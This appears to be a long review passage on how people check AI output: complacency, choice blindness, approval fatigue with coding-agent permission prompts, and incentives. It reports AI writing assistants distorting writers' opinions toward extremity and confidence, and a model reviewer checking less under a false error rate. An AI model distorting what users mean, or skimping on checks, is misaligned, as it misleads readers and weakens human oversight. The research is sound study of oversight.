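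The shift was also larger when the experimenters told people after every trial whether they were right. Someone who is told "correct" each time they answer "nothing there" soon learns that targets are rare. Reviewers of edits seldom get such quick feedback, so Caruso and colleagues' results may overstate the shift in reviewers.

### What an unchecked edit teaches

A lack of feedback causes a different problem. If the author accepts "will" without reading it, the report goes out and nothing happens. Any reader it misleads may never trace the mistake back to the edit. To the author, one more edit seems to have gone well, but it provides no evidence about the tool.

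The resulting error can be large. Suppose someone has accepted 500 edits but properly checked only 20, all of which were fine. At the usual 95% confidence level, those 20 checks are consistent with up to 14% of the tool's edits being harmful. If the person counts all 500 as successes, they will put the limit at 0.6%. By the cost-benefit rule, they will then check even less, and so collect less of the evidence that could correct the mistake. In Lijo's example, a person would have to check 352 drafts and find no errors in any of them to justify no longer checking.

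The simple rule *p* × *d* × *L* > *c* counts only the errors that a check catches, but a check also helps the reviewer estimate *p*. Early checks on an unfamiliar tool are therefore worth more than the rule implies, as are occasional checks on a familiar tool after an update.

A simulation in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) shows a similar pattern. Simulated users of a poor AI ended up trusting it slightly less if they had verified its output (0.497 on the model's scale) than if they had not (0.534). As the users paid more attention to what others were doing, verification fell to almost nothing. These numbers depend on the model's settings and don't measure how quickly real people would stop checking.

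Noticing an assistant's errors may not be enough to make people trust it less. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that people who received no feedback were less easily persuaded by an assistant's false claims than by true ones. Yet they later trusted the assistant that had made false claims as much as others trusted a helpful one. The researchers suggest that people need outside confirmation before they hold errors against the assistant. An author could likewise reject three bad edits in a row and then accept the fourth as confidently as before.

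### Complacency or good sense

The dispute over whether an author who stops checking is careless or sensibly saving time is partly about words. Whether an author is complacent depends on how much checking the edits warranted, and judging that requires some idea of *p*, *d*, *L* and *c*. A single harmful edit that got through doesn't prove complacency, because even the best policy in the worked example lets two through in every 500.

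The rest of the dispute is about facts, and the accounts make different predictions:

| Account | Checking should fall as | Checking should recover when |
|---|---|---|
| Bainbridge | the tool improves and the reviewer does less of the work | the reviewer does some of the work, or can follow the tool's reasons |
| Competing tasks | other work demands attention | the other work stops |
| Vigilance decrement | time on watch grows | the reviewer rests, or finds the task more engaging |
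| Habituation | similar prompts pile up | the prompt looks different |
| Cost-benefit choice | checks cost more, or errors seem rarer or cheaper | the stakes rise, or checks get cheaper |

The most informative experiment would keep the edits and working conditions the same and change only the stakes, or what reviewers know about the error rate. People who skip checks to save effort should check more when a miss has worse consequences for them. If they check more only after learning the true error rate, they were saving effort because of a false belief, which more accurate information could correct. If neither change affects how much they check, habit or a failure of attention is the better explanation.

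Most evidence doesn't separate these possibilities. Lijo discusses a study in which consultants used AI on a task chosen to be just beyond its abilities. They worked faster than consultants without AI but were 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer. They may have trusted the AI too much, or seen little reason to check carefully because a wrong answer in the experiment had few consequences for them.

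Lijo ran a version of the missing test with an AI model as the reviewer. When the instructions gave the true error rate, the model switched from checking nothing to checking everything at roughly the point where checking became worthwhile. When they understated the error rate tenfold, the model checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when the rate was accurate. A false belief about the error rate was enough to produce behaviour that looks like complacency, although a model that has just read the costs in its instructions decides much more methodically than a person with a deadline.

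Tiredness complicates the test with people. If fatigue is a mental signal that something else would be more rewarding, then people who check less over an afternoon are also saving effort. Offering a reward late in the session could help distinguish this from depletion, since a reviewer who has run out of a mental resource should not recover just because the pay went up. Hemmerich and colleagues report that rewards do improve performance on vigilance tasks, but only briefly, which fits both explanations.

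A reviewer who checks more when the stakes are higher may still check too little. An author who bears a sixth of the losses from missed errors will check more when those losses double, but will still skip checks that would save the whole group more time than they take. To find out whether reviewers check too little, a researcher would have to trace the missed errors to the people who dealt with the consequences and add up the time they lost.

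## Experiments on accepting edits to text

Researchers who plant errors in a text can see which ones each reviewer missed, which they cannot learn from a record of clicks. A 2005 experiment of this kind tested the spelling and grammar checker in Microsoft Word 2003. Sixty-five students at an American university edited a business letter, 37 with the checker on and 28 with it off. The letter contained five errors that Word underlined, five errors that it did not underline, such as "role-out" for "roll-out", and five instances of correct wording that it underlined.

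Word's checker helped students catch the errors it underlined. Students with lower admissions-test scores missed many of these errors without it, but caught about as many as higher-scoring students once Word underlined them.

The checker's wrong underlines led both groups to spoil more correct text than they did with it off, and the stronger students were no better than the others at resisting the bad advice. For example, Word underlines "regression" in "Multiple regression was run" and proposes "regressions". If the writer accepts, Word underlines "was" and proposes "were". The resulting sentence, "Multiple regressions were run", has no underlines, but it now means that the writer ran several analyses instead of one.

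With the checker off, the stronger students caught many more of the errors that Word doesn't underline than the weaker students did. With it on, the stronger students left about twice as many of these errors in the letter and did no better than the weaker ones. They could find such errors, so they had probably stopped looking where Word had drawn no line. The doubling is a rough estimate because it comes from 65 students in four groups. Still, an AI editor could have the same effect on the clinic report if the author works through the 40 suggested edits and assumes that every other sentence is fine.

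### Three ways to accept a bad edit

The students who followed a wrong underline had at least seen the suggestion. An author who accepts "will" in place of "may" might not have noticed the change at all. They might also have noticed it and let it pass, or liked it better. Two questions would separate these cases:

| What happened | Can the author point out the change? | Would the author take "may" back if it cost nothing? |
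|---|---|---|
| Did not notice "will" | No | Yes, once they see the change |
| Noticed and tolerated it | Yes | Yes |
| Noticed and preferred it | Yes | No |

The best way to help depends on why the author accepted the edit. Highlighting the change would help the author who missed it. The author who tolerated it needs an easier way to reject edits, or a better sense of why the change matters. The author who preferred it needs a reason to think "will" is wrong, such as a reminder that the pilot was small.

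Few experiments address both questions. Most measure how many edits people accept or how many characters they change, and these counts are the same for all three authors.

### Changes that people miss

*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) comes closest to addressing the first question. Fifty people picked the better answer from pairs of AI-written answers, as raters do to help train a model. In 200 trials, the researchers then presented the rejected answer as the participant's choice. Participants detected only 9% of these swaps. A preference for the swapped-in answers is unlikely to explain this, because participants had just rejected them.

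Psychologists call the failure to notice such swaps choice blindness. In earlier experiments, people missed 87% of swaps between faces and 67% of swaps involving their own moral attitudes, so authors may notice more when a text expresses something they believe. The participants here may also have cared little which answer they chose. Their choices matched existing ratings of the same answers only 56.1% of the time, when guessing would give about 50%. Some people who reported no swap still gave reasons that fitted their original choice, so asking people what they noticed can miss part of what they took in.

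People can also edit a sentence carefully and still leave it wrong. *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026) studied beginners who edited AI drafts of audio description, the spoken account of a video for people who cannot see it. Most editors kept some of the subtle errors, and errors about where things were in the picture were especially hard to spot. One participant rewrote a whole sentence about fritters and changed "chili sauce" to "ketchup", although the video showed only a red sauce and nothing identified which kind.

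Missing information is even harder to catch, because nothing on the page looks wrong. *For the record*, a review of research on software that drafts clinical notes from speech, points out that a clinician can correct a wrong dose by reading the note, but to notice a missing allergy they have to remember that the patient mentioned one. Checking is still useful. The review cites research in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. In simulations, clinicians spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each draft note, much longer than most authors would spend on a suggested punctuation change.

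### Choosing not to check

An author can also miss "will" because they decided not to check the edit. Le and Kunz (2026) studied this behavior in six experiments with 1,370 participants, published as *When humans stop thinking*. They define AI complacency as intentionally neglecting to validate what an AI produces.

In the first experiment, participants played an employee at a marketing agency and reviewed four AI-written posts for a clothing shop. They had already read the shop's opening hours and its offer of free shipping on orders over $50. Two posts were accurate. The third said the shop was open 24 hours a day, and the fourth promised free shipping on every order. Half the participants read that they had to check the posts thoroughly and justify their decisions to a manager. The others read that a basic check was enough and that no manager would look.

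Participants who felt less accountable scored higher on a questionnaire about complacency, and those with higher scores accepted more wrong posts. Each extra point on the questionnaire raised the odds of accepting the false opening hours by about 75%, and the false shipping offer by about 60%. Scores made no significant difference to whether participants accepted the two accurate posts. The pattern was similar in a second experiment, in which 160 retail workers reviewed an AI summary that said customers liked the colour options, although no customer had mentioned colours.

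Le and Kunz conclude that a lack of accountability causes complacency, which leads people to accept errors, but their main analyses support a weaker claim. They relate acceptance to how accountable participants said they felt, rather than comparing the two randomly assigned groups. Someone who dislikes checking might report feeling less accountable, score high on complacency and accept more errors, even if accountability caused none of this. In these analyses, accountability ratings had no significant direct effect on accepting wrong output, only an indirect one through complacency scores. In the first experiment, the instructions barely changed how accountable people felt, with the two groups rating their accountability at 6.07 and 5.63 out of 7.

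Two later experiments suggest when accountability might matter most. The link between feeling unaccountable and complacency was strongest when participants had a complicated procedure to follow and several other urgent tasks, as Parasuraman and Manzey's account of competing tasks would predict. In a test with a warranty claim, complacent participants were more inclined to trust wrong output when their performance depended on following the procedure, but not when it depended on the result. Someone who has followed every step may feel that they have checked enough.

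None of this shows whether the participants who accepted the false opening hours skipped the check or read the post and missed the error. A record of who went back to the shop's details before deciding would help distinguish the two cases.

### Preferring the AI's version

Writers may accept AI text because they like it, even when it misrepresents them. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 British adults each for their views on three political proposals. For every proposal, the writers rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. An AI model (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o) then wrote its own paragraph from the rating, the list or the writer's paragraph alone. The writers had to edit the AI's paragraph until it reflected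 their opinion, then choose which paragraph they would use to explain their view to someone.

The writers edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs, and most of the edits were minor. The rate stayed below 30% even when the model was given only the writer's rating of a proposal, such as 80 out of 100. In those cases the model had to make up the reasons for the rating, though the writers had just listed their real ones.

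Writers preferred the AI's paragraph in 63.0% of cases and their own in 15.7%, with no preference in the rest. They had already written their own paragraph, so choosing the AI's saved them no work. In about half the cases where they preferred the AI's paragraph, they said it reflected their opinion better than their own writing.

A separate group of 10,017 people then read the paragraphs without knowing that AI had written any of them. The comparison left out the cases in which writers had preferred their own version, and it included any edits the writers had made. The researchers also asked the writers how acceptable they would find each kind of change:

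| How the AI version made the writer or text seem | Change in readers' ratings (0–100 scale) | Writers' acceptance of such a change (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| More informative | +23.4 | 72.5 |
| Clearer | +9.5 | 80.8 |
| More relevant | +8.7 | 71.7 |
| More extreme in their opinion | +4.5 | 35.0 |

The AI versions also made writers seem more confident, more optimistic, less angry and better educated. The change was largest for writers whose own paragraphs sounded unsure, and there was hardly any for those who already sounded confident. Readers' impressions matched the writers' descriptions of themselves less well when AI had helped, which makes it hard to argue that the AI merely expressed what the writers really thought.

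The cases most relevant to routine editing are those in which the model reworked a paragraph the writer had already written. Readers' ratings then changed by an average of 4.8 points when the model was asked to "rewrite" the paragraph and 6.0 when it was asked to "improve" it, compared with 10.5 when the model had only the rating. Giving the model a draft therefore reduced the distortion by about half.

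Judging by their choices, the writers liked the AI's paragraph as a whole, but they may not have noticed that it made them sound more extreme. The 4.5-point shift is an average across ratings of thousands of paragraphs, and a writer looking at only one could easily miss it. The stakes were also low, since nobody would hold the writers to these opinions. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that people might edit more carefully when their job or reputation is involved.

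Letting people choose edits one at a time can give more evidence of which changes they want. In *Think Before You Accept* (2026), students picked from eight AI suggestions for their draft. The AI then revised the draft, and the students judged how well the result expressed what they meant. But they approved the suggestions before seeing how the AI would carry them out. A student who likes the suggestion "make the conclusion stronger" might not like a revision that uses "will".

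### Warnings and less distorting models

Röttger and colleagues tried to find out whether the writers knew what they were accepting. In a follow-up with 669 new writers, some had to acknowledge a pop-up warning before editing the AI's paragraph and again before choosing between the two versions. One warning mentioned unwelcome effects, such as AI's tendency to make political opinions seem more extreme. Another mentioned welcome effects, such as clearer writing, and a third mentioned both. None of them reliably changed how often people edited the AI's paragraph (23.1% without a warning) or preferred it (57.8% without a warning).

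The researchers infer that ignorance probably does not explain why writers prefer AI text. The result is evidence against ignorance of the general risk, but a writer who knows that AI tends to exaggerate opinions may still not know which sentence exaggerates theirs. An author could read a similar warning above the clinic report, agree with it and still miss "will". A better test would highlight the exaggerated sentence and show the original wording beside it. Each warning also went to only 154 to 185 writers, so the study could have missed a change of a few percentage points.

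A second follow-up, with 769 writers, tested a way to make the AI's paragraphs less extreme in the first place. Adding a 113-word instruction to preserve the writer's position reduced the shift towards extremity from 7.4 points to 6.2, a difference that could have been due to chance.

The other method worked better, cutting the shift to 3.4 points, less than half its original size. The researchers trained two models on the readers' ratings from the main study. One predicted how extreme an AI paragraph would seem. The other used the writer's list of reasons to predict how extreme the writer's own paragraph would seem. The AI then produced ten versions of each paragraph, and the system picked the one whose predicted position best matched the writer's, penalizing versions more for seeming too extreme than for seeming too moderate.

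Writers liked the selected versions less, preferring the AI's paragraph in 48.8% of cases, down from 58.9%. These versions also gave less of a boost to how clear, confident and knowledgeable the writers seemed, because readers tend to see people who sound clear and confident as more extreme too. This supports the idea that writers wanted the clarity and confidence and accepted the extremity that came with them.

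Writers may gain from the AI's distortions at their readers' expense. In another follow-up, readers could send up to 20 pence to a paragraph's author, who they believed would receive three times the amount sent and could return some of it. On average, they sent 1.56 pence more to writers who had used AI, and 2.49 pence more where the AI had distorted most. The most distorted AI paragraphs also changed readers' opinions more than the writers' own versions did. A writer who notices the exaggeration might therefore have a selfish reason to keep it.

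### When light editing is good enough

People edit AI text lightly even when money is at stake. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2026) asked 297 people with a background in computer science to edit three abstracts each for an imaginary conference. Some received the original abstracts of published papers, and others received abstracts that GPT-4o had written from extracts of the same papers. Some knew which kind they had. Participants received $15, and another $15 if at least two of three reviewers accepted a random one of their three abstracts.

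| Who wrote the abstract | Did the editor know? | Average characters changed | Abstracts accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | No | 310 | 73.0% |
| A person | Yes | 248 | 73.6% |
| AI | No | 245 | 70.6% |
| AI | Yes | 211 | 77.3% |

When editors did not know the source, they changed about 65 fewer characters in the AI abstracts. They also found these abstracts easier to read, and they edited less when an abstract read well. Trust in AI and experience with it made little difference. Editors with doctorates, however, changed the AI abstracts more, perhaps because they recognised habits of AI writing that others took for good writing.

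The lighter editing did not lead to significantly fewer acceptances. The reviewers compared each edited abstract with the published one, so they might have noticed a distorted claim. But the researchers had not planted errors in the abstracts, and had checked the extracts for accuracy before GPT-4o used them, so lighter editing does not by itself show overreliance.

The number of characters changed is a poor measure of how carefully people check a text. Changing "will" back to "may" counts as only four characters, less than 2% of the average number changed in AI abstracts whose source was hidden.

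Knowing that AI had written the abstract did not make people edit it more, which fits with the failure of Röttger and colleagues' warnings, but it may change the kind of edits they make. *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) examined how people edited AI and human abstracts. Among editors with at least a master's degree, knowing that AI was the source cut the share of restructuring edits by 16.1 percentage points and raised the share of substitutions by 18.8. The paper attributes this to a stigma against AI text. Editors who mainly swap words could correct "will" but might leave a misleading argument in place.

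### Prose that stays and code that goes

Programmers seem much less willing than writers to keep what an AI gives them. Davalos and Zhang (2026), in *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?*, analysed recordings of both groups. In 1,447 sessions, 63 people wrote stories and essays with suggestions from GPT-3, a model older than ChatGPT, and 92.8% of the characters that the AI inserted remained in the final document. The programmers did short tasks with AI assistance, and only 13.7% of the code completions they accepted survived intact.

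The two figures measure different things. Suppose a writer accepts ten suggestions of 50 characters each and cuts five characters from every one. The survival rate would be 90% by the measure for prose, which counts characters, and zero by the measure for code, which counts only suggestions left intact. Comparing what people discarded is fairer, and the gap is still large. Programmers discarded 62.2% of the completions they had accepted, while writers deleted 7.2% of the AI's characters.

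Writers also deleted only 9.6% of the characters they had typed themselves, so most of the 92.8% may simply reflect how people write short drafts. After accepting a suggestion, they paused for a median of 2.8 seconds, which is about nineteen times their usual gap between keystrokes and long enough to read a short phrase. GPT-3's suggestions were capped at 30 tokens, and keeping a phrase one has just chosen is very different from approving a rewritten page.

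Davalos and Zhang suggest that code gets more scrutiny because programmers can run it. When a program crashes, the programmer goes back to the code, but nothing happens when a sentence is wrong. This is plausible, although running the code would not reveal every silent error. The researchers also point out that the two groups differed in their participants, tasks and suggestion lengths. One group's recordings logged every keystroke, while the other's took a snapshot every 15 to 45 seconds.

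*Reading Between the Lines* found that programmers also sometimes accept code so that they can read it properly, so they had probably never decided to keep some of the completions they discarded. In a field study that Davalos and Zhang cite, developers removed AI completions in 31% of about 53,600 recorded sequences of work, which suggests that the laboratory figure may be high for everyday programming.

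People do not always keep AI prose. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) looked at how 75 health professionals in New York used AI-drafted replies to patients between October 2023 and August 2024. They used 19.4% of the drafts, and changes to the AI's instructions raised the rate from 12% to 20%. These professionals were writing to real patients, whereas the people in the GPT-3 sessions were paid to write stories and essays for research. Neither a low nor a high acceptance rate shows how carefully people checked the text.

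## Experiments on repetition, fatigue and low stakes

Most people who edited AI text in those experiments saw only a few pieces each, such as three abstracts or four posts. A reviewer at work may face dozens of suggestions in an afternoon and check the fiftieth less well than the first. Researchers test for this by giving people a long run of routine items and slipping in a bad one.

### Flight simulators and rare targets

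Psychologists ran such tests long before AI editors existed. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft in four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while watching for failures in an automated system that dealt with malfunctions. The system's reliability stayed constant, either high or low, for some people and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others.

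After about 20 minutes, people whose system had constant reliability were much worse at noticing its failures than people whose system varied. Everyone had been flying for equally long, so time alone doesn't explain the gap. When watching the system was their only task, people noticed failures very well whether or not its reliability varied. That fits the competing-tasks account and gives little reason to expect complacency from an author who does nothing else while checking the 40 edits.

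In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff tested how people search for things that rarely appear. Twenty young adults each did 1,400 searches for a tool, such as a hammer, among pictures of toys, birds, fruit and clothes. Half of the participants could reverse their last answer by pressing a key during the next search.

| Searches that contained a tool | Tools missed, no correction key | Tools missed, with correction key |
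|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

Before using the key, the second group had missed 27% of the rarest tools. They had therefore seen many of the tools they missed, but had answered "no tool" too quickly. A reviewer can make the same slip by clicking "accept" and then doubting the word "will". An undo button would help with that, but not with an author who never compares "will" with the pilot's results. Participants also averaged less than three seconds per search, which is closer to clicking through permission prompts than to reading a report.

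People sometimes broaden a category when examples of it become rarer, instead of missing more of them. Caruso and colleagues describe sorting tasks in which people who got no feedback began to count borderline cases as belonging to a category as it became rarer. A reviewer who rarely sees a harmful edit might similarly start objecting to harmless ones.

### One dangerous command among routine prompts

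In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment on the permission prompts of its coding agent, Claude Code. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to work in an environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about their approvals.

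Only 143 testers (13.6%) stopped the command. Auto mode, in which an automated check reviews each action, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how often only one of the two caught the command, and the rest of this table follows by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

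The testers were therefore a weak backup for the automated check, since they stopped only six of the 116 commands that it allowed.

Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate didn't change. This looks like approval fatigue, but fatigue can explain only about 36 of the 910 approvals. If all the testers had done as well as those who saw the command early, about 179 of them would have stopped it instead of 143. The testers who gave the other 874 approvals may have brought the habit of approving from their jobs, failed to understand the command, or seen no reason to care what happened in a test environment.

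It's also unclear whether anyone's attention declined. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people rather than the same people at different points in the session. Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor randomized the command's position. If the command appeared after a fixed amount of time, testers who clicked quickly would have seen more prompts by then.

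Suppose careful testers stop 32% of dangerous commands and hurried ones stop 2%, no matter how late the commands appear. If half of the testers who meet the command early are careful, that group stops 17%. If only one in ten of those who meet it late is careful, that group stops 5%. The rate falls even though no tester has become less careful. To rule out this change in the mix of testers, the vendor would have to randomly assign in advance the prompt at which each tester meets the command, and make sure that every tester reaches it.

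Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers or auto mode stopped routine commands in this experiment. A tester who refused prompts at random, 17% of the time at first and 5% later, would produce the same decline without reading anything. Auto mode's 89% would also be less impressive if it blocked many harmless commands.

The test environment could have affected the result in either direction. The testers had no files of their own to lose, so they had less reason to read the prompts, but they knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome. It published the experiment in the announcement that made auto mode the default, and that decision was easier to support because the testers did poorly and the automated check did well. The announcement doesn't include the commands, so readers can't judge how obvious the danger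 was.

Still, 910 approvals out of 1,053 is a lot, and only a very unusual test would make good reviewers perform so badly. The low overall rate is better evidence than the decline. Neither figure applies directly to edits. Anyone who reads and understands a dangerous command can see the danger, whereas "will" looks fine until the author remembers the pilot. But authors usually care more about their own report than a paid tester cares about a practice project.

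### Code that passes its tests

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller experiment that recorded much more of what reviewers did. Each of 36 people with at least basic Python skills did six short programming tasks with an AI agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's first version of the code was correct in one task, had a visible defect in another and had a silent defect in the third. The visible defect made the automated tests fail and came with a comment pointing out the problem, while the code with the silent defect passed the tests. The instructions warned that the tests covered only basic functions.

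In one task, the agent had to add up a gym member's charges and subtract any refunds, but its code ignored the refunds. Running the task's example might not reveal the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). In 34 (79%) of the 43 tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence in the final code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

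In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did more than run the required tests. But they examined a risk specific to the task in only 40, and produced evidence that could reveal the defect in 35. They recognised the defect in 30 of those 35 tasks and misread the evidence in the other five. Most of the participants who failed had already checked their work, so advice to check it would have been useless unless it specified what to check.

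Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Fixing a defect and testing the new code also take time, so this difference doesn't show that taking longer helps people find errors. Detection also wasn't always higher on tasks that took longer. Participants spent an average of 8.7 minutes on a task about merging class times and caught its defect in one of 12 attempts, while they spent 6.1 minutes on the refund task and caught its defect in nine of 12.

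Skill seemed to matter more than familiarity with AI. The seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of silent defects and the six beginners fixed 17%, though both groups were small. People who had used AI agents more did no better.

Participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. They aimed their checks better and interpreted the results better, though they didn't check more often. Between the rounds, the researchers showed them how their first three solutions had done, and one participant said that this made them suspect a trap. Practice may also have helped. Reviewers at work may not improve in the same way without such feedback.

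### After a visible failure

Participants fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 tasks (50%) when it came directly after a visible failure, but in one of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between. Perhaps a failure makes people alert and a single success is enough to make them relax again.

The 11 tasks came from only six people. If they had fixed three more defects, their rate would have been 36%, close to the overall 39%. The tasks also differed greatly in difficulty, with success rates from 8% to 75%. The gap remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, but they call the finding suggestive rather than conclusive.

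The explanation also fits the rest of the data poorly. Participants fixed about 40% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in the same round. If a failure made people briefly more alert, their performance should have risen above 40% and then fallen back to it. Instead, it rose only to 50% and then fell to 9%, which a temporary boost can't explain. Perhaps people who have fixed one failure and then seen a success trust the agent more than they did at the start. But with so few cases, chance may account for much of the drop to 9%.

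### Tired, bored, used to it or trusting

Someone who approves 60 prompts in a row may be tired or bored, or they may have stopped seeing the prompts or learned to trust the agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide what an agent may do, warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving rather than from growing trust. These causes should respond differently to changes in the work:

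| Why the reviewer approves too much | A rest break should | A new format should | A visible error should |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiredness | help | do little | help briefly at most |
| Boredom | help briefly | help while it is new | help briefly |
| Habituation | help somewhat | help most | do little if the prompts still look alike |
| Learned trust | do little | do little | help until good results restore the trust |

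Tiredness is a poor general explanation. In the flight simulator, people who had worked for the same length of time performed differently depending on how the automation behaved. Fleck and Mitroff's participants did 1,000 searches for rare tools at either the start or the end of the session, and the order made no systematic difference. They missed many tools even though the program suggested a break every 200 searches. The programmers did better in the second half of their session than in the first.

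However, these sessions were all shorter than an afternoon of code review, and working with AI may tire people faster than they expect. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) found that AI help with reading code increased people's workload, regardless of code size or their experience. The paper argues that this was because they had to understand the code and compare the AI's output with their own understanding. A higher workload does not necessarily mean that people miss more errors.

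The evidence for boredom is stronger, at least for simple searches. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) analysed 60 people who looked for a letter T among Ls in 1,420 displays. The T appeared in 10% of displays for some people and 50% for others. After one in four displays, the researchers asked whether the person had been thinking about something else. People missed more Ts when their minds had wandered, and in displays with a T, their minds wandered more if Ts were rare. Once the researchers accounted for mind wandering, the rarity of Ts added little to their predictions of who would miss one.

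The researchers couldn't assign people to daydream, so that doesn't prove that mind wandering caused most of the misses. The result also doesn't fully match the earlier search experiment. People whose minds wandered were slower to decide that there was no T, whereas Fleck and Mitroff's participants had been answering about a quarter of a second faster just before they missed a tool than just before they found one. Some people may miss errors because they are rushing and others because their minds are wandering. A forced delay might help the first group, but would give the second more time to daydream.

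Learned trust explains the flight simulator results well, since people whose system kept changing had less chance to come to rely on it. It could also explain why the programmers improved after seeing their results. Habituation is plausible for permission prompts, which look alike, but Anthropic's experiment didn't vary their appearance.

*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to stop people missing rare targets. Making people slow down didn't help, nor did having two people search together. Only inserting short bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, though it also led to more false alarms. The bursts could have relieved boredom, taught people to expect more targets or lowered their threshold for reporting one, so their success may not show why people had been missing targets.

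Anthropic's set-up could separate the causes if every tester saw the dangerous command at the same point, say the 60th prompt. Just before it, a random quarter of testers would take a break, a quarter would switch to redesigned prompts, a quarter would see an obviously broken command, and the rest would continue as before. If one of these changes raised the share of testers who stopped the dangerous command from 5% to 17%, an experiment with a little over 100 testers per group would have about an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

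### Raising the stakes

One of the programmers said they would have checked more if the tasks had been high-stakes. Few experiments have tested whether people check AI output more when the stakes are higher, and the ones described here involved answering questions or judging pictures rather than reviewing edits. They varied the money at stake, not professional responsibility. Le and Kunz tried to vary accountability, but their instructions barely changed how accountable people felt.

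Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, apply a cost-benefit rule like the earlier one to someone who can either accept an AI's answer or work out their own. Let *A* be the chance that the AI is right, *S* the chance that the person would be right alone, *e* the cost of the effort and *r* the difference in payoff between a right answer and a wrong one. The person does best by accepting the AI's answer when

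*A* ≥ *S* − *e*/*r*

Suppose the AI is right 60% of the time, a person working out the answer would be right 80% of the time, and avoiding that effort is worth 1.5 pence to them. If a right answer pays 6 pence and a wrong one pays nothing, accepting the AI's answer is worth 3.6 pence on average and working it out is worth 3.3 pence after subtracting the effort, so they should accept the AI's answer even though it is less likely to be right. If a right answer pays 18 pence, accepting is worth 10.8 pence and working it out is worth 12.9 pence, so they should work it out. Higher stakes should therefore reduce overreliance if people can do better than the AI when they try.

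*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) reports an experiment in which 114 people did a hard task with AI help. They overrelied on the AI less when the bonus for doing the task properly was larger.

*Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2025) found the opposite. People with more at stake took longer over each diagnosis but accepted more of an AI's wrong answers. The 52 participants looked at pictures of creatures made of blocks and diagnosed an invented bone disease, first alone and then with an AI that was wrong about 12 of the 40 pictures. In the low-stakes group, the disease was mild and participants expected a £1.50 bonus, which would shrink if their accuracy fell below 75%. In the high-stakes group, the disease was life-threatening and participants expected a £4.50 bonus, which would shrink below 90% and disappear at 75%. Always following the AI would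 have given 70% accuracy and lost the high-stakes group the whole bonus.

Johnson suggests that the participants found it hard to verify their own judgments and deferred to the AI under pressure. In terms of the earlier rule for when a check is worthwhile, the experiment raised *L*, the loss from an error, without raising *d*, the chance that a check would catch it. An author who has lost the pilot's data is in a similar position. Telling them that the report will go to the health minister may make them spend longer on the word "will", but it won't help them decide whether the word is right.

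The study was small, and the larger bonus came with a stricter target and a more frightening disease, so any of the three could have caused the result. Both groups also rated the importance of the diagnoses at a median of 5 out of 5, so these changes may not have made the task feel more important.

In one experiment from *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people asked for AI advice less often when money was at stake. Access to the advice made their answers less accurate whether or not money was at stake. In a later experiment that paid for each question, the money improved accuracy only when AI advice was available. It also made people more willing to withhold an answer, with or without access to the AI. For reviewers of edits, withholding an answer would mean leaving a doubtful change pending.

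Higher rewards for finding rare errors may not fully offset the effect of their rarity. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, rarity had a stronger effect than reward when rarer targets carried higher rewards.

Employers could also pay people to rely less on the AI. Holstein and colleagues tested this with 180 people, who identified blurry pictures with AI advice under one of three payment schemes with the same maximum payout. The standard scheme paid 6 pence for each correct answer. A flat bonus scheme paid 3 pence, plus 3 more if the person chose to solve the picture independently and got it right. A targeted scheme paid 3 pence, plus 6 more for solving it independently, only when the AI was unsure.

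| Payment scheme | AI answers accepted without trying | Final answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 50.5% | 64.3% |
| Flat bonus | 13.0% | 63.2% |
| Targeted bonus | 19.9% | 65.3% |

The flat bonus cut acceptance by about three-quarters and made the answers slightly worse. The targeted bonus helped most on pictures that people usually judge better than the AI, where it raised accuracy from 49.9% to 57.3%. It also increased mental effort, and people judged fewer pictures in the five minutes allowed.

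Some people collected the bonus by choosing to solve a picture and then giving the AI's answer. They did this for 45.4% of pictures with the flat bonus, compared with 17.3% under the standard scheme. These figures probably overstate the gaming, because someone who works out the right answer will match the AI whenever it is also right. But participants described doing it deliberately, and one said they would take the extra payment if they were fairly sure and the AI agreed. Similarly, if a company paid reviewers for every AI edit they rewrote, they could rewrite many commas and still miss a serious error such as the mistaken "will".

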